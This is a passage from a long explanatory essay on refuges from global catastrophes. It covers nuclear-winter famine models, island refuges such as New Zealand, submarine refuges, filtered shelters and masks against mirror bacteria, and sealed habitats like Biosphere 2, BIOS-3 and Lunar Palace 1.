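In the smallest war, the calories from the world's main crops fall by an average of 7% over five years. In the largest, they fall by about 90% after three to four years. The figures in the last column are for a scenario in which countries stop trading food and each gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, leaving nothing for the rest. On these figures, hunger in the smallest and largest wars kills roughly ten to fifteen times as many people as the weapons do.

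The model leaves out things that could make the famine milder or worse. It assumes that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, though real farmers would try to. It also assumes that they keep their normal supplies of fuel and fertiliser, which a world war would probably interrupt.

The amount of soot is a bigger uncertainty, because Xia and her colleagues assumed the amounts in the first column. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere, with little effect on the climate. Robock and his co-authors replied that the simulated area, based on an American suburb, contained too little flammable material to represent a dense South Asian city.

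*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report that Congress requested, traces the effects from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to farming and society. It finds important gaps in knowledge at each stage. Nobody has good estimates of how much fuel a modern city contains, how much of it would turn into soot or how high the smoke would rise. The report recommends that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

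This uncertainty matters most for small wars, where it could make the difference between a famine and a mild cooling. Even a third of the soot assumed for a war between the United States and Russia would be 50 million tonnes, slightly more than in the scenario that leaves 2.5 billion people without food.

The week of food in a Swiss or Finnish household would make little difference in such a famine. National reserves are larger. Switzerland requires companies to store several months' supply of staple foods, and Finland keeps at least six months of grain. With strict rationing, these reserves might cover the first winter. After that, people would depend on whatever they could still grow, catch or import.

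### Why island nations might do better

Some islands have advantages in a nuclear winter. Most likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, so southern islands would probably escape the blasts and the heaviest fallout. Oceans cool more slowly than continents, which keeps island climates milder. In the simulations by Xia and colleagues, Australia and New Zealand fare much better than most countries. Spring wheat supplies much of Australia's food in the model, and its yield falls only slightly or even rises in the cooler weather.

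New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island nations in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022). They first identified the islands that could still feed their people during a severe nuclear winter, then compared those islands on wider measures of resilience, including energy supply, manufacturing and social stability. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best.

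These five would survive in different ways. Australia has an enormous food surplus and a fairly broad industrial base. Many people in Vanuatu and Solomon Islands grow their own food with little machinery, so losing imports would disrupt them less, but they could not restart modern industry on their own. That would probably satisfy Hanson, since he wanted to fill refuges with subsistence farmers. Jebari, who wanted survivors to rebuild industry, would have to rely on Australia or New Zealand.

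Such a ranking depends on which measures it includes and how much weight each gets. National statistics also describe countries in normal times, so they cannot show how well a government would ration diesel or keep order after most of its trading partners had collapsed.

### New Zealand without trade

Food is New Zealand's great strength. Wilson, Prickett and Boyd (2023), in *Food security during nuclear winter*, calculated that its main food exports contain enough energy to feed the whole population 3.9 times over. They then applied three estimates of how far a nuclear winter would cut production there:

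| Nuclear winter | Cut in production | Exported food, as a multiple of the population's needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8% | 3.6 |
| Moderate | 28% | 2.8 |
| Severe | 61% | 1.5 |

Even in the severe case, the food that New Zealand normally exports would be more than enough to feed everyone at home. But much of it is milk, which is difficult to handle without fuel and spare parts for the tankers that collect it from farms and the factories that dry it into powder. New Zealand also imports most of the wheat it mills for bread.

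New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its petrol and diesel. Since January 2025, the law has required fuel importers to hold stocks equal to 28 days of normal petrol use, 24 days of jet fuel and 21 days of diesel. The diesel would last much longer than three weeks if the government reserved it for farms and food transport, but rationing would have to start almost at once. Boyd and colleagues have studied how New Zealand could grow rapeseed for biodiesel to keep the most important farm machines running.

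Other shortages would build up more slowly. Hydropower supplies most of the country's electricity, so generation could continue without imported fuel, but the power stations and the grid need foreign parts. Tractors, computers and telephone equipment would wear out too. Almost all medicines are imported, including insulin, and people with type 1 diabetes would die soon after the stocks ran out. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures like these could trigger one another and lead to a rapid breakdown of society, even with food available.

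New Zealand has a good chance of avoiding starvation but is much less certain to remain an industrial country. Fairly ordinary measures would help, such as larger fuel reserves, local biofuel, more coastal shipping and a rationing plan written in advance. They would also help in a smaller crisis that interrupted shipping for a few months, which makes them easier to justify than a bunker.

### Refugees and attack

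Xia and colleagues expect that Australia and New Zealand, which would still have food, would see an influx of refugees from Asia and other hungry regions. In the severe case, the foods New Zealand usually exports could feed about eight million people, under three million more than live there now. The extra food would help many people, but only a tiny fraction of the billions who would be starving. Distance and a shortage of ship fuel would keep most of them from reaching New Zealand, since even Australia is about 2,000 kilometres away.

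Turchin and Green raise a harder problem in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. During a pandemic, a refuge might have to turn refugees away because they could bring the disease with them. The policy that best protects the islanders would then leave others to die at sea. A government could reduce this conflict by preparing quarantine sites on outlying islands, although a fast-moving disaster might overwhelm them.

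Turchin and Green want an island refuge to have air and sea defences against looters and autonomous weapons, but they note that a significant military base could become a legitimate target in a major war. Australia already faces this problem because it hosts facilities that matter to the American military, including the Pine Gap intelligence base. New Zealand has banned nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships since 1987 and is a less obvious target. Its reputation for safety has drawn foreign billionaires to buy property there.

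### Quarantine in 1918 and 2020

The evidence on islands and pandemics is better, because people have tried isolation. On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* from Auckland reached Apia in Western Samoa with influenza on board. New Zealand, which governed the territory, allowed the passengers to land. About 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. In neighbouring American Samoa the governor, John Poyer, imposed a strict quarantine on ships, and Turchin and Green report that nobody there died of the disease.

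Two neighbouring territories with the same language and similar ways of life make an unusually good comparison. Other islands fit the pattern. McLeod and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions*, reviewed eleven territories and found that the four that had kept the virus out or delayed it with strict quarantine had lower death rates than the rest. New Zealand was just as remote but did not keep the virus out, and lost about 9,000 people out of little more than a million.

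In 2020 New Zealand acted differently, closing its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March and starting a strict national lockdown six days later. By the end of the year about 25 people there had died of Covid-19, or 5 per million, compared with over 1,000 per million in the United States.

Boyd and Wilson's *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2019), published only months before Covid-19 appeared, scored twenty island states in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. All had more than 250,000 people and no land borders. Australia ranked first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed about 35 people per million in Australia and 80 in Iceland. It had killed more than 1,000 per million in the United Kingdom, which also consists of islands but did not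 close its borders early. Island governments have the option of isolating their countries, but they need to do so quickly.

New Zealand's success also depended partly on its response. The first case arrived on 28 February 2020, three weeks before the border closed, and the country needed a lockdown to stop the virus from spreading internally. This worked because the virus was already known and there were tests for it. A disease with a long incubation period could infect people all over an island before anyone thought of closing the border. In August 2021 the more contagious Delta variant got through the quarantine system, and a few weeks later the government gave up trying to eliminate the virus. Most people had been vaccinated by the time infection became widespread in 2022, but Covid-19 still killed more than 2,000 people that year.

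New Zealand kept trading despite the virus and the border closure. Ships brought fuel, machinery and medicines, and the vaccines were developed and made abroad. An island that had to outlast the rest of the world would get none of these. It would also have to maintain its quarantine for as long as the disease survived elsewhere, possibly in animals. Turchin and Green point out that migratory birds can carry influenza to remote islands. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, might also spread through the environment without any human carrier.

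A public shelter would be a poor refuge in a pandemic. Its filter can clean incoming air, but the people inside have only a square metre of floor each, so one infected person could spread the disease to everyone else in the room.

### Small islands and submarines

Turchin and Green also consider much smaller refuges. They think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands would be suitable. Their ideal island lies several thousand kilometres from any large settlement and has between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants, fertile land, fresh water and a harbour. It also has a mountain at least a kilometre high, as protection against the enormous tsunamis an asteroid impact could cause. An airstrip would be a disadvantage, since planes bring diseases quickly. No island suits every danger. A polar island might stay habitable during extreme warming but freeze in a nuclear winter, when a tropical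 one would be safer. They therefore see the variety of islands as a protection in itself, much as engineers use different designs so that backups don't all fail at once.

The island might be a home port for a submarine. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green argue that existing nuclear submarines are the cheapest place to start. A submarine can make its own oxygen and fresh water, move away from danger and hide from attackers. The reactor of an American Ohio-class missile submarine can run for 15 to 20 years without new fuel, but the vessel can stay underwater for only three to six months. Turchin and Green guess that between 35 and 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any time.

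They first propose changing how navies equip and staff these vessels. They estimate that if half of each crew were women and every submarine carried seeds, textbooks and some tools, the world would gain 20 to 60 modest refuges at little extra cost. The next step would be to convert a retired submarine for $100 million to $1 billion, replacing its weapons with food and equipment for 100 to 300 people. They estimate an Ohio-class vessel could hold supplies for five years. A fleet of about ten purpose-built submarines would cost around $100 billion and take decades, and they doubt it would be worth the money.

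A submarine crew with five years of supplies might outlast the worst of a nuclear winter, which people in a public shelter could not. But missile submarines are targets in a nuclear war, and a navy that needs its crews to fight may not want to train them as settlers. The survivors would eventually have to come ashore and farm, so Turchin and Green would give each refuge submarine an island with a dock, stores and fertile land. They call the idea "Plan B" and would rather governments remove the dangers than prepare to survive them.

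## Sealed shelters against mirror bacteria and engineered pandemics

Quarantine works against diseases that people carry, but it would do much less against a microbe that lived in soil and dust and spread on the wind. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, might live and spread this way. Ulrik Horn has designed a cheap plastic shelter that would keep a few people almost completely isolated from them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wants to protect whole countries, though less completely, largely with masks and improvised clean rooms.

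### Why the outdoors could become dangerous

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of the most important ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by binding to molecules on their surface, and they would bind poorly to reversed molecules.

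In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants. Adamala had herself worked towards making a mirror cell. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Snyder-Beattie compared the result to a world where nobody had an immune system. If a tree outside a house were infected, the wind could carry the bacteria indoors.

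Mirror bacteria would also have weaknesses. They could feed only on the limited range of nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and could not pick up useful genes from ordinary bacteria. Snyder-Beattie expects they would not take over the soil but might be present in tiny amounts almost everywhere.

He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not more than 80%. This wide range is one person's judgement. The speed of spread is just as uncertain. A bacterial disease of plants can take more than a year to cross an orchard, but insects and travellers could carry one much faster.

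Some existing antibiotics should still work on mirror bacteria, so doctors could probably treat some infections, but nobody could treat all the crops and forests. People might also need the drugs every day for life, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US antibiotic production, including drugs for farm animals, would cover only about 10% of the US population.

### Horn's plastic shelter

In *Last Line of Defense*, Horn describes a plastic tent with a fan that draws in outside air through several high-efficiency filters, one after another. As in a Swiss shelter, slightly higher pressure inside keeps unfiltered air from leaking in. Strong gusts could overcome this pressure, so the tent would stand inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

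Engineers measure such protection in logs. Each log is a tenfold cut in the number of particles that get through, so 3 logs let through one in a thousand. Horn works out how many logs a shelter needs as follows:

1. Four people with 40 cubic metres of fresh air each a day, about twice what they need, use 58,400 cubic metres a year.
2. If every cubic metre contains 10⁷ microbes, about 6 × 10¹¹ of them reach the filters in that time.
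3. For a 1% chance that even one gets in, the filters can let through no more than about one in 6 × 10¹³. That is 13.8 logs, which Horn rounds up to 14.

The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The figure of 10⁷ comes from the worst dust storms on record, and Horn treats every microbe in them as a mirror bacterium. He also assumes that a single bacterium would kill everyone inside. If ordinary air held 10,000 bacteria per cubic metre and one in a thousand was a mirror bacterium, the same calculation would give about 8 logs.

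One high-efficiency filter lets through about 1 particle in 2,000, a 3.3-log reduction. Five in a row would give a reduction of more than 16 logs if each caught particles independently of the others. But all such filters are worst at catching particles of about 0.3 micrometres, so a particle that gets past the first filter is more likely than average to get past the next.

The best evidence on filters in series comes from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, which tested them because some plants had to vent air containing plutonium dust. Horn seems to be referring to the work that ended with *Performance of Multiple HEPA Filters Against Plutonium Aerosols* (Gonzales, Elder and colleagues, 1976). He reports an average of 12 logs of removal and a worst result of 10. In his scenario, 12 logs would let in about one microbe every two years, and 10 logs would let in more than one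 a week. He is fairly confident that better or additional filters could reach 14 logs.

Proving it would be difficult, because a direct test would have to send about 100 trillion particles at the filters and be able to detect a single one on the other side. Engineers could test each filter separately and multiply the results, but that assumes the filters fail independently, the same assumption that failed for software. Horn also found no experiments on whether positive pressure keeps particles out at this level. He relies on calculations and on the opinion of a cleanroom specialist, who thought it impossible for even one particle to drift in against the airflow.

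Critics of the design worry more about leaks around the filters than through them. Horn replies that he would put the fan at the inner end of the air supply and arrange the pressures so that leaks always run from clean areas to dirty ones. This deals with holes in the ducts, but not with air that slips around a filter through a worn seal. Waste is another weak point, since the occupants would have to expel up to 50 litres a day without letting anything flow back.

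Horn estimates the cost of materials for one shelter as follows:

| Item | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | 3,900 |
| Plastic enclosure | 10,300 |
| Water steriliser | 4,000 |
| Waste system | 2,000 |
| Off-grid power | 12,000 |
| Food for six people for a year | 7,200 |
| Protective suit | 2,000 |
| Hydrogen peroxide generator for decontamination | 5,000 |
| Total | 46,400 |

This comes to $7,733 for each of six people, roughly 1,700 times less than Jebari's lowest estimate for an underground refuge. The figure includes only one suit and leaves out labour, a well and the building around the tent. The power estimate is for Spain's Mediterranean coast. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the shelter would still be far cheaper than an underground refuge.

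Horn founded a company to sell the shelters and planned to build the first in early 2025. He wants governments to prepare for mass production but thinks they could wait for a clear threat before starting it. He thinks a few hundred shelters might be enough to prevent extinction, though a functioning society would need many more. Because these few hundred would all have the same design, a seal that hardened after eighteen months in one would probably harden in the others at about the same time.

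### Four pillars for whole populations

Snyder-Beattie's October 2025 plan covers engineered pathogens in general. Governments could prepare a drug or vaccine for each known type of germ, but an attacker could choose one they hadn't prepared for. The Soviet Union, for example, developed plague that resisted many antibiotics and tried to combine smallpox with Ebola. Snyder-Beattie therefore starts from the fact that all pathogens must physically enter the body to harm it.

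The plan has four pillars, and he thinks the first three could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion:

| Pillar | Target | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | A good respirator within 24 hours for most of the world's critical workers | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the United States |
| "Biohardening" of buildings | Instructions that let ordinary people give a building 3 to 5 logs of protection within two weeks | $5–10 million a year |
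| Detection | Recognition of any new pathogen at least a month before most people catch it | Under $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | Rapid development of drugs and vaccines after an outbreak starts | No estimate |

He favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters. It lets through about 1% of particles, lasts six months between filter changes and keeps for at least ten years in storage. If two people wear these masks, and the masks filter exhaled as well as inhaled air, only about 1 particle in 10,000 gets from one person to the other. This might be enough to stop even a very contagious disease from spreading.

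To prevent a collapse of basic services, 12 million to 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes, depending on the estimate. The budget for 30 million respirators allows less than $17 each, but most now sell for $20 to $80, so the plan depends on a bulk discount or a cheaper design. Even at $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion, which is modest for a national defence programme.

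Masks work only if people know they need them. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified it, and an airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone fell seriously ill. The detection pillar would look for unfamiliar genetic material in routine samples and aim to raise the alarm when about 0.1% of people had been infected. Standard sequencing might miss mirror bacteria because it uses natural enzymes that cannot copy mirror-image DNA. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

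Horn agrees that his shelters are not the answer to pandemics that spread from person to person. People who moved into one during a stealthy outbreak might already be infected.

### Why one plan needs 14 logs and the other 3 to 5

The two targets differ by a factor of at least a billion, mainly because Horn and Snyder-Beattie have different aims. Horn wants a handful of people to have a 99% chance of surviving a year in the worst conditions he can justify. Snyder-Beattie wants to keep most people alive until researchers find something better, using equipment that a country could produce in weeks. A 10% yearly death rate would be a failure for Horn's shelter. It would also be terrible for a country facing extinction, but nine in ten people would still be alive to run power stations and develop treatments.

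The number of microbes a person breathes in is:

N = C × V × 10^(−L)

C is the number of mirror bacteria per cubic metre of outdoor air, V is the volume of air breathed and L is the protection in logs. A person who breathes 20 cubic metres a day takes in 7,300 a year, which gives these totals:

| Mirror bacteria per cubic metre | With 3 logs | With 5 logs | With 14 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 (Horn's case) | 73 million | 730,000 | 0.0007 |
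| 10 | 73 | 0.7 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.007 | almost 0 |

A 5-log reduction would be useless in Horn's worst case. If the air held only one mirror bacterium per ten cubic metres, though, it would meet his 1% standard, and a 14-log reduction would be excessive.

When a reader questioned the lower target in 2026, members of Snyder-Beattie's team gave three reasons for it. Mirror bacteria would have to compete for food, so they would probably be rare in most outdoor air. People might have to breathe in more than one to become infected, because the airways trap and remove many particles. People would need the protection for only a year or a few years. All three reasons are plausible, but no one has measured any of them, and the team says it is still unsure how much protection people would need.

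Aiming for 14 logs may not cost much more. Horn says that an extra filter or two adds little to the price of a shelter, and that the big increase comes from replacing an ordinary room and air cleaner with a sealed, pressurised tent. Few households could make that change in two weeks, which limits the usefulness of his design for whole populations.

### Suits, food and electricity

People in either kind of shelter would sometimes have to go out. The best suit Horn found cuts exposure by a factor of more than 50,000, or 4.7 logs. In his worst case, someone outside for an hour would encounter about 17 million microbes, of which around 330 would get through the suit. Horn writes that an hour outside requires 7 logs of protection, but his own 1% standard requires about 9.

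He suggests going out when levels are low and moving between shelters and vehicles through tunnels filled with hydrogen peroxide vapour. Laboratories already transfer germ-free animals this way, but nobody has shown that the method works for people as well as he needs it to.

At 10 mirror bacteria per cubic metre, the suit would let in about one every 3,000 hours, while a standard elastomeric respirator would let in roughly one every six hours. Snyder-Beattie accepts that this respirator might not be good enough against mirror bacteria, because they would come from the environment rather than from another person who could also wear a mask. He would consider more protective models, some of which cut exposure by a factor of 1,000, or adding a battery-powered supply of filtered air.

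Neither plan yet solves the food problem. Horn's budget covers a year of stored food, with a few indoor plants for vitamins, but mirror bacteria might still be killing crops when the food ran out. One of Snyder-Beattie's colleagues wants at least three major industrial economies to increase their food stocks by a quarter. That could give them time to build factories that make food from algae or from bacteria that feed on methane. Growing enough food inside a small sealed space is much harder.

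The shelters and clean rooms also depend on electricity. If the fan stops, the pressure drops, and outside air can enter through any hole. Horn includes solar panels, batteries and a propane generator, but he hopes governments would protect utility workers and keep the grid running. Improvised clean rooms would depend on the grid even more. The two plans could therefore complement each other, with Snyder-Beattie's masks protecting the workers who keep power stations running and Horn's tents protecting laboratories where people worked on a cure.

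### Can people turn their homes into clean rooms?

The evidence on improvised clean rooms is still very limited. In 2026 one of Snyder-Beattie's colleagues reported rough tests in which tape and towels reduced the particles that are hardest to filter by a factor of only about 30 (1.5 logs). The goal is to publish a guide by the end of 2027 that lets untrained households achieve a thousandfold reduction and maintain it for a week.

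A hobbyist's experience suggests that even the first step can be awkward. *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, by chillphysicsenjoyer, describes an attempt to pressurise a British flat without damaging it. A plastic sheet did not work because tape would not stick properly to the brick around the windows. Rigid foam board fitted better, but chillphysicsenjoyer had not yet sealed it to the wall or installed a fan and filter.

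Whole houses are even harder to pressurise. An American contractor who has measured air leaks in thousands of buildings suggests that most houses would need to be kept about 25 pascals above the outdoor pressure to stop ordinary wind from pushing air in. By the standard leakage formula, a typical older house in the north-eastern United States would need about 4,300 cubic metres of filtered air an hour to maintain that pressure, or 2,900 after intensive sealing. A household furnace fan moves between 1,400 and 3,400 cubic metres an hour, and less when pulling air through a dense filter. Very airtight modern houses need far less air, but for most families it would make more sense to seal a single room.

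Horn warns that gusts can exceed 100 pascals, four times the pressure the contractor recommends. A room in the middle of a house would avoid much of this pressure, which is also why Horn puts his tent in a barn. People would also need a way to test the room for leaks, because they can't see them. Particle sensors that cost less than $100 struggle to measure very clean air.

### Why prevention comes first

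Horn writes that most effort, at least for now, should go into preventing a mirror-life catastrophe, and that he works on shelters because his skills suit that work better. He calls shelters "a desperate, last-minute effort" to save what could be saved. They would keep some people alive in a hostile environment, but he has no clear plan for how they would eventually leave, and the danger outside might never pass.

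Snyder-Beattie also calls prevention a top priority and presents the four pillars as a backup. The case for prevention is unusually strong for mirror bacteria, because they do not exist and building one would take a major scientific effort that funders and governments could stop early. A hostile state may already have a secret programme for other engineered pathogens. The colleague who reported the tape-and-towel tests expects stockpiling masks to achieve more than most efforts to prevent engineered pathogens, but makes an exception for mirror bacteria.

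Scientists could forgo creating mirror organisms and still pursue other work in mirror biology. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, notes that individual mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, and reports that experts broadly agree nobody should create a whole mirror organism.

The strongest official step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bans federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, in the United States or abroad. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose their federal grants for up to five years. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. It also generally allows work done purely on computers.

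According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will hold back research on infectious diseases. This objection is to the policy as a whole, which mostly covers natural pathogens that scientists make more dangerous.

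Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research as of September 2026, and that scientists disagree about a ban. Snyder-Beattie's colleague wants every country able to make mirror life to have binding restrictions by the end of 2028, but in 2026 counted only about ten people working on the problem full-time.

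## Biosphere 2 and other sealed habitats

Horn's plastic shelter draws in outside air and holds a year of food, but a fully sealed habitat has to renew its own air and water, and eventually its food. Since the 1960s, Soviet, American and Chinese researchers have shut small crews inside such habitats, mostly to prepare for life on the Moon or Mars. Their results also show how realistic it is to keep people alive underground for decades.

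### What one person needs each day

A sealed habitat must supply oxygen, remove carbon dioxide, recycle water, provide food, treat waste and get rid of heat. Plants can do several of these jobs at once. They absorb carbon dioxide, release oxygen and give off water vapour, which the crew can condense and drink.

Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky (1997), in *Bios-3*, list what one person needs per day, based on a Siberian habitat of that name:

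| Supplies per person per day | Without recycling, kg | With recycling, kg |
|---|---|---|
| Food, dry weight | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Oxygen | 1.28 | 0 |
| Drinking water | 5.13 | 0 |
| Water for washing and cleaning | 5.70 | 0 |
| Salt and toiletries | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Plant nutrients and water filters | 0 | 0.35 |
| Total | 13.07 | 0.60 |

Closure is the share of these supplies that the habitat regenerates. It was about 95% by weight here, but that figure overstates how self-sufficient the habitat was, because water and oxygen make up 93% of the weight. A habitat that recycled all of both and grew no food would still have 93% closure.

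It is more useful to ask how long a store of something will last:

T = S / (d × (1 − r))

A sealed habitat's supply of food or water lasts S / (d(1 − r)) days, where S is the amount in store, d is the daily need and r is the share of that need met by recycling or growing. Recycling 98% of the water therefore makes the stored water last 50 times as long, while growing 73% of the food makes the stored food last less than four times as long.

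### Two years in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a glass and steel building of about 1.3 hectares in the Arizona desert, cost roughly $150 million. Its builders included a small rainforest, savannah, desert, marsh and ocean, as well as a farm and living quarters. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 and came out exactly two years later.

The Biosphere 2 crew were often hungry. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994) lists a total harvest of 6.6 tonnes from a farm of 2,000 square metres, including 1.3 tonnes of sweet potatoes and a tonne of bananas, but only 440 kilograms of grain and about 50 kilograms of meat. The glass and its frame blocked about half of the sunlight, which reduced yields. In the first year, crew members ate an average of 2,125 kilocalories a day. That would be enough for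 many office workers, but the crew spent about a third of their time growing and processing food by hand. According to Salisbury and colleagues, they initially lost around 10 kilograms each.

The crew's blood pressure and cholesterol fell, and *The Less We Eat, the Longer We Live* cites this as evidence that eating less is good for health. But hungry people would struggle to keep up farm work for decades.

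The crew member Mark Nelson explains in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (2018) that the designers deliberately stocked the wild areas with far more species than they expected to survive, so that important ecological roles would have a backup. Yet Macmillan's textbook chapter *A desert experiment gone awry* reports that more than a third of the plant and animal species died out, including most of the vertebrates and every pollinating insect. Having several kinds of pollinator did not help because conditions in the building suited none of them. Cockroaches and ants flourished, and vines overran some of the food crops.

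The crew also quarrelled. Jebari mentions depression, factions and failures of communication, and suspects that hunger and low oxygen made them worse. Nelson agrees that tensions were serious but says nobody in the crew sabotaged the building, because they all knew their lives depended on it. In April 1994, however, while a second crew was living inside, two members of the first crew opened the doors from outside and broke several panes of glass during a dispute over the project's management.

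### Where the oxygen went

Oxygen in Biosphere 2's air fell from 20.9% to 14.4% in about 475 days (Dempster, 2008, *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*). Breathing became about as hard as it is at an altitude of 4,000 metres.

Nobody knew why the oxygen had fallen. When people, animals or microbes use up oxygen, they give off a roughly equal volume of carbon dioxide, so the missing oxygen should have raised carbon dioxide to about 6.5% of the air, or 65,000 parts per million (ppm), which would have been extremely dangerous. The Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014) gives a winter peak of only 4,500 ppm. The building had a machine that removed carbon dioxide, but a crew member calculated in a message from inside, *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), that the machine accounted for only about a fifth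 of the missing oxygen.

In 1994 the geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and his colleagues traced the rest by studying carbon isotopes and the building's concrete. They reconstructed the following process:

1. The builders had filled the habitat with rich soil, up to five metres deep in places, to feed the ecosystems as they matured. It contained about 540 tonnes of organic carbon.
2. Microbes fed on this carbon, using up oxygen and releasing carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the exchange.
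3. Bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of the carbon dioxide, which reacted with calcium hydroxide to form calcium carbonate: Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O.
4. The oxygen in that carbon dioxide was now locked in the walls, where plants could not reach it.

The concrete probably saved the crew from carbon dioxide poisoning, but it also removed the clue that would have pointed to the soil.

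A leakier building would have hidden the problem. Dempster models the oxygen level as a balance between two processes, a steady loss inside and a leak that lets fresh air in. In the simplest case, the shortfall eventually settles at:

shortfall = f / r

Biosphere 2 lost an average of 0.014 percentage points of oxygen per day. If 1% of its air had leaked in and out each day, the shortfall would have settled at 1.4 points, leaving the air at a comfortable 19.5%. But Biosphere 2 exchanged less than 10% of its air in a year, so leakage could not make up the loss. A refuge faces the same trade-off, because a tight seal keeps out poison or germs but lets small imbalances inside accumulate.

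In January 1993 the managers pumped in oxygen. The crew had other outside help too. One member left for surgery on an injured finger soon after the start and returned with a bag of supplies, and the crew also ate food stored before the doors closed. The largest input was energy. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* puts the average electricity supply at 700 kilowatts, or nearly 90 kilowatts per person, and the peak at 1,500. A separate plant outside sent in hot and cold water to control the temperature.

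### BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1

Soviet scientists had already achieved steadier results in a far smaller space. In 1972 they completed BIOS-3, an underground steel box in Krasnoyarsk with about the volume of a family house (315 cubic metres). Crews of two or three lived there for six months in 1972–73, four months in 1976–77 and five months in 1983–84. They grew wheat, vegetables and chufa, a sedge with oily tubers, under powerful lamps.

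The plants, helped in the first experiment by tanks of algae, renewed all the air and water. Nelson and colleagues say BIOS-3 produced about half the food the crew needed, while *Human Functions in a Biological Life Support System* (Gitelson and Okladnikov, 1997) reports that it produced 93% of the plant part of the diet. Freeze-dried meat arrived through an airlock once a month. The habitat also took about 400 kilowatts of electricity from a hydroelectric plant and used river water to cool the lamps.

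The crews stayed healthy and their weight changed by no more than a kilogram, but during the second experiment, solder, steel and filters unexpectedly released metals such as lead and nickel. Levels of several metals rose ten- to twentyfold in the plants and their water but remained below harmful levels, and better materials solved the problem in the third experiment. The crew burned inedible straw and never returned the ash to the crops, so only about 20% of the minerals stayed in circulation. A habitat that had to last for decades would need to recover the lost minerals or store a large supply of fertiliser.

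The longest test of this kind took place in Beijing, where Beihang University ran the Lunar Palace 365 experiment from 10 May 2017 to 15 May 2018. Two groups of four volunteers took turns in a 500-cubic-metre habitat, Lunar Palace 1, and the longest single stay was 200 days. They grew 35 kinds of plants and fed leftover leaves and processed straw to mealworms, which they ate for protein. The habitat recycled all its oxygen and water and two-thirds of its solid waste. It supplied all the plant food but only 73% of the diet by dry weight. Overall closure was 98.2%.

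| | Biosphere 2 | BIOS-3 | Lunar Palace 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest experiment | 2 years | 6 months | 370 days |
| People inside | 8 | 2–3 | 4 |
| Area for food crops, m² | 2,000 | up to 63 | 120 |
| Oxygen | Outside supply needed | All recycled | All recycled |
| Food | Mostly grown inside | About half or more grown inside | 73% grown inside |
| Other outside supplies | Power, heating, cooling | Power, cooling water, plant nutrients | Power |

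In another Chinese experiment, four people spent 180 days in a sealed habitat in 2016. Their crops did not provide enough food, so they also had to eat packaged meals, according to *Simulated manned Mars exploration*. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that their daily intake still fell from about 2,600 kilocalories in the first month to 2,000 in the fifth.

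The trend since 1972 is encouraging. Christophe Lasseur of the European Space Agency told *New Scientist*, in remarks that Pieuvre reprinted, that such systems can now support people for long periods, though not indefinitely. I think his assessment is fair if "long" means a year or two.

### The space station and recent isolation tests

The International Space Station relies on machines instead of plants to recover water from urine and moisture in the cabin air. NASA announced in 2023 that the system had reached its target of recovering 98% of the crew's water, up from 93% or 94% before engineers added a unit to treat the brine left over from urine. A given stock of water now lasts about three times as long.

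Oxygen is harder. The station makes it by splitting water with electricity, then uses the leftover hydrogen to turn some of the crew's carbon dioxide back into water:

2H₂O → O₂ + 2H₂

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

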